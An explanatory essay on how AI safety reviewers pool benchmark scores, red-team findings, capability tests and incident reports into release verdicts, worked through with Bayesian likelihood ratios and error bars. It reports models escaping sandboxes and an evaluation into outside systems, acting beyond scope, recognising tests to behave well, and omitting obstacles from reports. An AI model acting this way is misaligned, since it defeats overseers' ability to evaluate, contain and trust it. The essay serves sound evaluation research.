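# How evaluators combine serially reported evidence about AI systems into safety judgments

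## What a safety reviewer is asked to combine

Companies that build large AI models test them before release. Some tests measure whether a model could help a person do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Others look for behaviour the developer never intended, such as acting outside an assigned task or giving a false account of the work. The testing yields dozens of separate results, each called an item. The reviewer, a person or team inside or outside the developer, combines the items into an overall judgment on the system, called the verdict. The verdict may be a rating, a probability, a risk level or a decision to release.

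Combining the pieces of evidence into a verdict is difficult because they measure different things in different units, some of them conflict, and they rarely arrive together.

### Kinds of item

The simplest piece of evidence is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. A capability test comes closer to real misuse, because testers give the model a dangerous task in a closed environment and count how often it succeeds. OpenAI ran one such test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. Its model GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of an attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, no model solved the 15 hardest challenges. A reviewer should weigh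 both results in the same verdict, but it isn't obvious how far the second should offset the first.

Testers also measure whether a model takes a forbidden shortcut when one is available. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain the model). A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

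Red-team findings come from people or other models who try to provoke harmful output. One success proves that the failure is possible, but a week without success is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because another team with more time or a cleverer idea might still succeed.

Expert ratings are grades that specialists give to a model's work, or to work that people did with its help. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, but the graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants also said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without it. Staff surveys collect similar self-reports, for example when a developer asks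 its employees how much a model speeds up their research.

The last kind of evidence is the incident report, which describes something that went wrong outside any planned measurement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* recounts how, in 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such a report is vivid and describes real events, unlike a benchmark, but it usually omits the number of runs that passed without incident.

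### How much one item can carry

A score is evidence about safety only when combined with an account of how harm would occur, and even then it can mislead. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) gives some early, fairly frank examples. Trivial formatting changes, such as labelling the answer options (1) instead of (A), could change accuracy by about 5% on MMLU, a popular benchmark covering 57 tasks. On BBQ, a test of social bias, some of the company's models scored 0, which means no bias. Staff took this for progress until one of BBQ's developers asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, which they were not.

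Evaluators would probably have caught this by following the rule in Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* to define exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to count needless refusal as a failure alongside harm.

The models in the 2023 post are outdated, but two of its other observations remain relevant. Red teaming had no standard procedure, so findings from two teams were hard to compare. Anthropic also concluded, after an outside group audited its models, that the auditors could have found more concerning behaviour if the two sides had shared more about their methods. A clean audit result therefore depends partly on the auditor as well as the model.

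Several evaluators were still cautious when they spoke to NPR in September 2026 for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that each widening of scope, from a model to a system to several interacting agents, adds variance to the final result. Neither seems to think the work is pointless, and Mallen thinks the tests have produced fairly strong evidence that when current AIs game a task, they do not do so for a long-term goal beyond it.

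The evaluators' other big worry is that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model with stricter safeguards) expressed suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The fall from 21% to 3.1% in the sandbox figures above may therefore reflect some better conduct and some better test recognition. A reviewer who counts the fall as good news and the test recognition as a separate piece of bad news misses that the test recognition makes the fall weaker evidence of better conduct.

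A safety reviewer also has to consider how much time evaluators had. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for Astra and narrowed its assessment, but got four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators' ties to developers matter too. NPR describes evaluators who depend on developers for access, and Accenture, the consulting firm whose evaluators Anthropic is embedding, also has a business deal to promote Anthropic's products.

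### The documents

Most items of evidence reach outside readers in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. The card mixes test results with the developer's own verdicts, and may give few details about how testers got the results.

A risk report assesses the overall level of danger rather than a single model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, bases its chapter on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims concern the harm to expect from known and unknown misalignment and the chance that safeguards would contain it. A list of limitations and the overall assessment follow.

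In a safety case, the writers argue step by step from evidence that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose. The risk report has much the same structure.

### What a verdict looks like

Anthropic expresses its verdict on misalignment as a risk level in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, noted that the company had rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as very low, and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Less than six weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low". Anthropic said it was less certain after incident disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, so the rating rose because of that uncertainty rather than a worse test score. In November the rating for Mythos 5.2 was still low, despite the much better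 sandbox result.

In the second form, the reviewer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold that the developer set beforehand. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon (its CB-1 threshold), but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one (CB-2). It held this judgment "with some uncertainty". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the levels High and Critical. According to company statements that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter Sol both reach Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, while only Astra reaches High for self-improvement, the capacity to help improve AI systems. OpenAI released both anyway, with tighter restrictions on cybersecurity requests. A threshold judgment concerns what a model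 can do, but whether the model is safe enough to release also depends on its safeguards.

The third form is the release decision itself. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to stop short, according to Digital Trends, but it was worse at staying within users' limits and less reliable in describing what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In the remarks that both outlets report, Jain did not say what score would meet the bar.

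Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI never shipped GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation. When reporting on its work, the new model more often omits obstacles it ran into than GPT-6 Astra does. This seems similar to the fault that contributed to GPT-6.1's cancellation. The fault may have been milder this time, or other evidence may have outweighed it, but we can't tell which from the two decisions alone.

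### Why the items arrive one after another

Part of the reason is that tests finish at different times. On 3 September, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had gone beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases on a test of staying in scope, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. At the end of the month, Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported a test on which the new model did far worse than the older one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested GPT-6 Astra before release in simulated cybersecurity work. The model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that plants malicious code in software other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

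The tests used different tasks. AISI ran its own with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, and it noted that awareness of the simulation might have affected behaviour. Both figures can be correct, but a reader who formed an opinion in early September had to revise it.

The same thing happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. Two weeks after its release, news broke that it had beaten AISI's hardest network-intrusion test in all 12 attempts, which UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* relays from The Guardian. Again, the protections against cyber misuse were off and the simulated network had no security staff watching for attacks, so the test did not show whether the model could have stayed unnoticed. AISI still thinks such results are more likely to understate the models' abilities than to overstate them.

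Models also change while reviewers are still reading about them, so an item about one version is only indirect evidence about the next. After the September card, OpenAI issued *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October for updated versions of two smaller models, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October for a model named GPT-6.1 Terra, and the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November. Another version, for everyday chat, followed within about a week with its own threshold verdict. Interia's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that this version reaches High for self-improvement, although GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

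Reviewers encounter evidence in sequence even when they read a finished document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts its assessment of dangerous capabilities on page 71, after material on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), health advice, factual errors, and about fifty pages on alignment and monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts that assessment near the front, straight after the section on internal use. Both cards open with a safety overview, so anyone who starts at the beginning reads the developer's summary before the data behind it. The text may also change after publication. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists corrections on 6, 10 and 17 February, and the 10 February correction added links to a separate report on sabotage risk that Anthropic published that day.

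Incidents can come at any time, often after a safety judgment has been published. Anthropic's change of rating from "very low" to "low" is an example.

### Ways of judging

A reviewer can judge such a stream of results in several ways. In item-level judgment, the reviewer decides what a single result indicates and how strongly, without yet reaching a verdict on the system. The reviewer must eventually combine the items into one verdict, and the rule for doing so, written down or not, is the pooling rule. In holistic judgment, the reviewer forms a verdict from an overall impression, without a stated pooling rule.

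In step-by-step rating, the reviewer states an updated judgment after every item, while in end-of-sequence rating, the reviewer reads everything and then states one judgment. For the two scope results for GPT-6 Astra, a step-by-step reviewer would record one judgment after OpenAI's 0% and another after AISI's 29.2%, while an end-of-sequence reviewer would record a single judgment after reading both. There would be an order effect if a colleague read the same two results in reverse and reached a different final judgment for that reason alone.

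Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's borderline verdicts are holistic in this sense: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He adds that this mostly produces good decisions, and he agrees with the company on CB-2 and, tentatively, on low misalignment risk. He rejects its verdict on an autonomy threshold, citing a then days-old estimate by the evaluation nonprofit METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. He is judging from outside, and the internal process may be more formal than it looks. Still, he fairly asks what higher number in the biology results would have triggered the threshold, and nobody outside the company can answer that without a stated pooling rule.

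### What evidence there is on reviewers

No known experiment has given professional reviewers the file on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) and varied the order or layout of the items, though an unpublished one may exist. Such an experiment would be hard to run because the whole field of evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate that Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom gave NPR.

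The available evidence is of four kinds: published reviews of real models, experiments in which people rate simpler AI systems, research on judgment in law, intelligence analysis and science, and tests of language models acting as judges. Only the published reviews concern actual safety verdicts, and they don't show whether the same reviewers would have reached a different conclusion if they had seen the same items in another order. Experiments can show this, but with other people and other material. The work on language models is relevant to safety review because Anthropic's August *Risk Report* already includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.

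## What the evidence should add up to

If two reviewers read the same evidence in different orders and reach different verdicts, at least one of them has made a mistake. Probability theory provides a standard for measuring how large the mistake is. The reviewer judges how strongly each item of evidence favours the claim that the system is safe, then calculates the combined strength of all the items.

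### Odds and likelihood ratios

Let S be the claim that a model is safe for a particular release, and let E be one item. The item's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

$$LR(E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \text{not } S)}$$

The upright bar means "given". A ratio above 1 favours safety, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence either way. If safe models pass some test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 30% of the time, a pass has a ratio of 3. Only the contrast between the two rates matters, so if safe models pass 99% of the time and unsafe ones 97%, a pass is almost no evidence of safety. Doctors use the same quantity when they divide a diagnostic test's true positive rate by its false positive rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003)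 works through this example.

The ratio applies to odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The probability that the claim is true equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so even odds (1 to 1) are 50% and odds of 4 to 1 are 80%.

The rule for updating follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that S is true and E occurs equals both P(S | E) × P(E) and P(E | S) × P(S), so

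$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E)} \qquad P(\text{not } S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}{P(E)}$$

Dividing the left equation by the right one removes P(E), the overall probability of the result, which hardly anyone could estimate. What remains is the odds form of Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds on } S \text{ after } E = \text{odds on } S \text{ before } E \times LR(E)$$

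The prior odds are the odds before any evidence. They reflect what the reviewer knew at the start, such as how similar models have turned out.

A reviewer can add the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician Good calls the logarithm of the ratio the weight of evidence, and prefers it to rival measures of confirmation philosophers have proposed. Alan Turing used it for codebreaking in 1941, in units he named bans and decibans (tenths of a ban). One deciban is a ratio of about 5 to 4, and Good considers it about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

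### A dossier of five items

The following dossier and its ratios are invented. A reviewer starts with even odds on the claim "safe for this release" and reads five items, treating each as independent of the others.

| Item | Likelihood ratio | Odds on safety so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: good score on a refusal benchmark | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| B: clean behavioural test | 2 | 6 | 86% |
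| C: serious red-team finding | 1/6 | 1 | 50% |
| D: capability test below its danger threshold | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| E: good score on a second refusal benchmark | 3 | 12 | 92% |

The red-team finding exactly cancels the two good results before it, and the reviewer ends at odds of 12 to 1, or 92%. Someone who reads the file from the bottom up passes through 75%, 92%, 67% and 80%, and also ends at 92%. Someone who reads the red-team finding first drops to 14% before rising to 92%. The intermediate judgments differ, as they should, because the readers have seen different evidence at each stage.

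With independent items this is just the fact that 3 × 2 equals 2 × 3. The result also holds when the items are connected, provided that the reviewer makes each later ratio conditional on the items already read. For any two items, the probability of seeing both can be split in either direction:

$$P(A \text{ and } E \mid S) = P(A \mid S)\,P(E \mid A, S) = P(E \mid S)\,P(A \mid E, S)$$

The same holds with "not S" in place of S. Dividing one by the other gives

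$$LR(A) \times LR(E \text{ given } A) = LR(E) \times LR(A \text{ given } E)$$

Both sides equal the ratio for the pair, which is the same in either order. The argument extends to any number of items by adding them one at a time. So if a reviewer's final verdict on a fixed file depends on the order in which they read the items, they have made at least one mistake in weighing the evidence.

The word "fixed" matters because the sequence can itself be informative. If a developer kept running tests until one came out well and then stopped, the ratios should account for that. Otherwise, Good's advice seems sound. He suggests remembering that the order in which one heard the evidence is not entirely relevant, and imagining that it had arrived in some other order.

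### Items that overlap

The 92% depends on the items being independent given each hypothesis, which they probably are not. Stand-alone ratios can be multiplied only if, among safe models, passing A leaves the chance of passing E unchanged, and the same is true among unsafe models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says that the outcomes of distinct experiments will usually meet this condition, but two refusal benchmarks may well not. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) describes public jailbreak datasets as often overlapping, and widely used ones as mostly repetitive in structure.

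Suppose that E largely repeats A. Among all models, 90% of safe ones and 30% of unsafe ones pass E, a ratio of 3. Among models that have already passed A, 96% of safe ones and 80% of unsafe ones pass E, because an unsafe model that passed A has mostly learned to refuse prompts of that kind. E's ratio given A is 96/80, or 1.2, which is less than one deciban in Turing's units. Using 1.2 instead of 3 lowers the final odds from 12 to 4.8, and the probability from 92% to 83%.

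E has the lower ratio because the reviewer read it second, not because it is a worse benchmark. If the reviewer had read E first, E would have had the ratio of 3 and A the ratio of 1.2. The combined ratio is 3.6 in either order. A reviewer can easily make the mistake of counting both results in full, which gives 9.

Now suppose the reviewer also learns that the model recognised test B as a test. A safe model would have behaved well anyway, so the pass rate for safe models stays at 90%. But an unsafe model that recognises a test has good reason to behave well, so perhaps 75% of such models pass instead of 45%. B's ratio drops from 2 to 1.2. (This assumes that safe and unsafe models recognise the test equally often. If they don't, the recognition is itself evidence.) The odds that the model is safe are now 2.88 to 1, a probability of 74%.

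None of the five results changed between 92% and 74%, but the odds on safety fell by a factor of more than four.

Test recognition could weaken the evidence more than this if it affected several items at once. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, considers a model that adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is under test. Every result then depends on that strategy, which limits how much all the tests together can reveal. Ten clean results from such a model might provide little more evidence than one.

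Dependence can also make items of evidence stronger together than apart. A model can do well on a refusal benchmark by refusing everything, and it can do well on a test for needless refusal by answering everything. A good score on only one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that the model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but good scores on both are strong evidence because neither strategy does well on both tests.

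### How precise one item is

A ratio cannot be more trustworthy than the measurement behind it. According to item D, a model stayed below a danger threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is success in 20% of attempts and the model succeeded in 15%. Whether this result justifies a ratio of 4 depends a good deal on the number of attempts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. What interests the reviewer is the score over the whole population, and the observed score is an estimate of it. For pass-or-fail questions the standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is

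$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the observed share and n the number of questions. The observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. With 40 attempts, a score of 15% has an interval of roughly 4% to 26%, which includes the threshold. With 400 attempts it runs from 11.5% to 18.5%, which doesn't.

Many safety tests are relatively small. Beyer and colleagues report that commonly used harmful-prompt datasets contain 100 to 500 prompts, and calculate that 75 successful attacks out of 150 give an interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the attack success rate. Running the same test again can also give a different score, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing such tests, warns that one model's score can change between two runs by more than the reported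 gap between two models.

The formula assumes that questions are drawn independently. Test writers often produce questions in groups, such as variations on a template or translations of one question, and a model that fails one question in a group tends to fail the others. Miller calculated standard errors with and without correcting for this, using real results from Anthropic models. The corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, 1.88 times on MGSM, a set of translated maths questions, and only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

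A rough correction divides the number of questions by the design effect:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. If item D's 400 attempts were 25 attempts at each of 16 tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4 and the 400 attempts would carry as much information as about 118 independent ones. The interval would widen to 8.5% to 21.5% and again include the threshold. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because standard corrections for clustering understate the error when there are fewer than about 50 clusters, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper that reviews the statistics.

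Repeated answers to one question raise the same difficulty. Kaur's example is the card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model. The card reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that draw a harmful response (0.33% to 3.09%) but can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

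Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, because some questions are hard for every model and pairing cancels out that shared difficulty. Kaur estimates that without pairing, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful prompts, the evaluator would detect it only 22.6% of the time.

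### What zero failures prove

Safety tests often end with no failures. The standard error formula is unreliable in that case because it gives a standard error of zero, as though the reviewer were certain of the failure rate.

A better approach is to ask how high the true failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p) raised to the power n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

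$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero failures in 300 trials put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. The bound falls to 0.57% with zero failures in 520 trials, and to 0.14% with zero in 2,100. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports its own results this way. Its check for false alarms found none in 20 components, and the paper gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, against a preset tolerance of 20%. It adds that the limit may not hold for kinds of component outside the sample.

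Kaur's figures for the chance that a model passes without failure show how quickly this kind of evidence weakens as the harm becomes rarer.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

An upper bound on the harm rate does not determine a likelihood ratio, because the ratio also depends on which rates count as safe and unsafe. Kaur compares a harm rate with half that rate. (Kaur's ratios put the unsafe hypothesis on top, so they are inverted here.) A clean run of 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%. That run favours safety by a factor of nearly 14 if "unsafe" means 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, but by a factor of only 1.3 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

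A clean benchmark can be good evidence about common failures and nearly useless about rare ones. Kaur argues this forcefully, and it usefully corrects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless. One of the paper's headline claims is that, if an unsafe model fails at a 1% rate, a clean run of 520 carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed failure. This is less striking than it sounds, because an unsafe model should have failed about five times. A single failure therefore also favours the safe hypothesis, as Kaur acknowledges later. The two results point in opposite directions only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%, and below half that rate the single failure is the stronger evidence.

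If the question is instead whether the model can do the harmful thing at all, one reproduced failure nearly settles it. This is why item C in the dossier can outweigh a whole benchmark.

Evaluators can also get stronger evidence from a skilled red team. Suppose the team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then has a ratio of 9 in favour of safety, because 90% of safe models survive and only 10% of unsafe ones do. Reaching that ratio with benchmark prompts would take about 4,400 of them at the 0.1% rate. If the team breaks 85% of the safe models too, the ratio is only 1.5. Kaur's numbers are illustrative, but they show why a reviewer also needs the team's success rate against safe models to judge how strongly a failed campaign supports safety. The campaign counts as a single trial, even if it involved a hundred prompts, because each prompt built on the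 last.

These bounds apply only to the kind of input that was tested. A clean result gives no bound for other kinds of input from users or attackers unless there is reason to think the model behaves similarly on both. Kaur compared the text of two popular adversarial benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Ordinary queries are not attacks, so the benchmarks could still resemble real misuse. Kaur knows of no public collection of real attacks large enough to check this.

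### Averages and rare severe failures

A test average weights every question equally, even though some failures are more harmful than others. Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 prompts acceptably, for an average of 99%. That score may be fine if the ten failures are rude replies scattered over ten topics. But if all ten are among the 100 prompts about synthesising toxins, the model fails one time in ten on the topic that matters most.

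Differences in severity make this problem worse. Suppose one model fails in 2% of uses and each failure causes 1 unit of harm, while another fails once in 10,000 uses and each failure causes 10,000 units. The second has the higher pass rate, 99.99% against 98%, but its expected harm per use is 1 unit, fifty times the first model's 0.02.

The rare failure may not show up in the sample either. If a severe failure occurs once in every 1,000 uses, 300 trials will show no failures about 74% of the time. The scores are then identical, which looks like exceptional consistency. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) treats this problem formally for systems that learn to act while keeping their costs below a limit. A system whose average cost is above the limit can still produce a uniform sample, so a valid confidence bound must keep some margin even when the sample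 shows no variation.

Reviewers need the dossier to list severe harms separately, with their own count of trials, because they can't recover those figures from an average.

### From a probability to a release

Even if the reviewer accepts 74%, whether to release the model also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. As Good puts it, the right action usually or always depends on utilities as well as on the weight of evidence.

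The simplest version has two mistakes, releasing an unsafe model and holding back a safe one. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of holding back a safe one. Releasing has the lower expected cost when P(not S) × L is less than P(S), which is to say when

$$\text{odds on } S > L$$

Odds of 2.88 that the model is safe justify release if releasing an unsafe model is twice as bad as an unnecessary delay, but not if it is ten times as bad. In the second case, the naive odds of 12 would have justified release, so overlooking the overlap between two benchmarks can reverse a decision. If the harm is a hundred times worse than delay, the reviewer needs to be 99% confident that the model is safe. Kaur calculates that reaching this level from even odds, using clean benchmark results alone, takes 915 prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

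Two reviewers can read the evidence correctly, agree that a model is 74% likely to be safe, and still disagree about releasing it, because they differ on how bad it would be to release an unsafe model or withhold a safe one. If the file records only "release" or "do not release", it is hard to tell whether they disagreed about those harms or about the tests.

A developer rarely has only those two options. It can restrict who gets the model or what it will answer, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra's cybersecurity requests, which changes both the claim under review and the consequences of being wrong. It can also run another test. At L = 10 and odds of 2.88, one more campaign by the skilled red team described above would settle the decision either way. If the team failed to break the model, the odds would rise to about 26, and if it succeeded, they would fall to about 0.3. A third refusal benchmark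 probably wouldn't change the decision, whatever the result.

### Are the ratios just opinions?

The obvious objection is that nobody measured the 3, the 2 or the 1/6. A reviewer who already likes the model can pick generous ratios, and the final percentage then makes a guess look precise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Bayes' theorem points out that people who disagree about whether a hypothesis is true can often agree on how probable a result would be if it were, particularly when an experiment was designed to make those probabilities known. Evaluators could run more experiments of this kind, such as running a test on a model known to have the dangerous capability and counting how often the test detects it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report the resulting detection rate. The likelihood ratio also requires the rate at which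 the test wrongly flags acceptable models, which is harder to measure because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable.

Where no measurement exists, a reviewer can use a range of ratios. Suppose reviewers of the corrected dossier agree on everything except the red-team finding, to which they assign ratios from 1/10 to 1/3. The final probability then lies between 63% and 85%. If the decision requires 99%, the disagreement doesn't matter, because even 85% falls short. If it requires 80%, the disagreement could change the decision, so the reviewers know to investigate the red-team finding.

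The result is less reassuring when the prior odds vary. Prior odds from 4 to 1 against safety to 4 to 1 in favour leave a final probability of safety anywhere from 42% to 92%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic notes that strong evidence often turns wide prior ranges into narrow final ones, but the evidence in this dossier isn't strong.

Reviewers can also check judged ratios against one another. Good suggests splitting the evidence into pieces and seeing whether separate judgments agree with a judgment of the whole. Turing supplied another check, which is that the average ratio in favour of a false hypothesis, over all the results a test might give, must be exactly 1. Test B, as judged before anyone knew that the model had recognised it, can serve as an example. If 90% of safe models and 45% of unsafe ones pass, a pass has a ratio of 2 in favour of safety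 and a fail has a ratio of 10/55, or about 1 to 5.5 against. The average for an unsafe model is 0.45 × 2 plus 0.55 × 10/55, which is 1. A reviewer who would have explained away a fail cannot count the pass at 2, because the average would then exceed 1.

Dropping the numbers wouldn't remove the subjectivity. A reviewer who reads the red-team finding and remains fairly confident has given it a modest weight, even if no one writes it down. Writing it down at least lets a colleague object to it. But the numbers can create false confidence, so 74% is best read as what the stated ratios imply, not as a measured property of the model.

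### Safe compared with what?

A harder objection is that "safe for this release" and "not safe for this release" are too vague to give any result a definite probability. A model might be unsafe because it yields to simple jailbreaks, because it behaves well only under observation, or for some reason nobody has imagined. The probability that an unsafe model passes a refusal benchmark depends on why it is unsafe.

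It helps to narrow the claim by naming the harm, the users, the safeguards and the highest acceptable failure rate. The reviewer can also list the ways the claim might be false and assess how well the evidence fits each one. The odds against safety are then the sum of the odds of each alternative relative to safety.

This shows that passing one benchmark can weaken the evidence from passing the next, which the single ratio hid. Suppose an unsafe model has a three-quarters chance of being the kind that has weak refusals and passes a refusal benchmark 10% of the time. It has a one-quarter chance of being a second kind, which behaves well under test and badly elsewhere, and passes 90% of the time, as a safe model does. An unsafe model then passes benchmark A 30% of the time, which gives A its ratio of 3. But once an unsafe model has passed A, the chance that it is of the second kind rises from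 a quarter to three-quarters. Its chance of passing E is now 70%, so E's ratio is about 1.3, even if the two benchmarks share no questions.

More refusal benchmarks would hardly help. Their combined ratio can never exceed 4, because in a quarter of the unsafe possibilities the model passes them exactly as often as a safe model would. Good points out that results are usually independent only if both hypotheses are specific enough to fix the probability of each result. "Unsafe" is not that specific, so overlap between safety items is probably normal.

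According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on inductive logic, a hypothesis nobody has considered might fit the evidence better than any of the listed alternatives. A probability calculated only among those alternatives is therefore an upper bound on the true one, because adding another can only lower the claim's probability. If the dossier's reviewer considered only two ways for the model to be unsafe, 74% is the most that the evidence can support.

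## How people pool results without a formula

Reviewers who never write down a likelihood ratio still have to combine the evidence into a verdict. Psychologists have studied how people do this since the 1960s, mostly with students and online volunteers who judged invented people, court cases or urns of coloured balls. These experiments apply to safety reviewers only by analogy, though one series comes closer because its volunteers audited a simulated AI system. In many of these tasks, people's judgments look more like an average of the items of evidence than a product of likelihood ratios.

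### Averaging

The psychologist Norman Anderson developed information integration theory to describe how a person forms one judgment from several pieces of information. The theory has three steps, which *Modeling Emotional Valence Integration From Voice and Touch* applies to judgments of emotion. The person gives each piece of information a subjective value on a common scale (valuation), combines these values into an overall impression (integration), and expresses the impression as an observable answer, such as a position on a slider (response). For a safety reviewer, valuation would turn "3.1% of sandbox scenarios" into something like "80 out of 100", and integration would combine the 80 with the values given to the other evidence in the file.

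The theory allows several integration rules, including adding and multiplying. The one that departs most usefully from Bayes' rule is the weighted average:

$$R = \frac{w_0 s_0 + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_n s_n}{w_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here R is the overall judgment, s is an item's value and w is its weight. *Understanding audiovisual affective processing* distinguishes the value, which is how good or bad the item seems, from the weight, which is how strongly it counts. The terms with a zero stand for the person's initial impression before seeing any item. An item's weight may also depend on its place in the sequence, as in the model of running judgments in *People display consistent recency and primacy effects in behavior and neural activity*.

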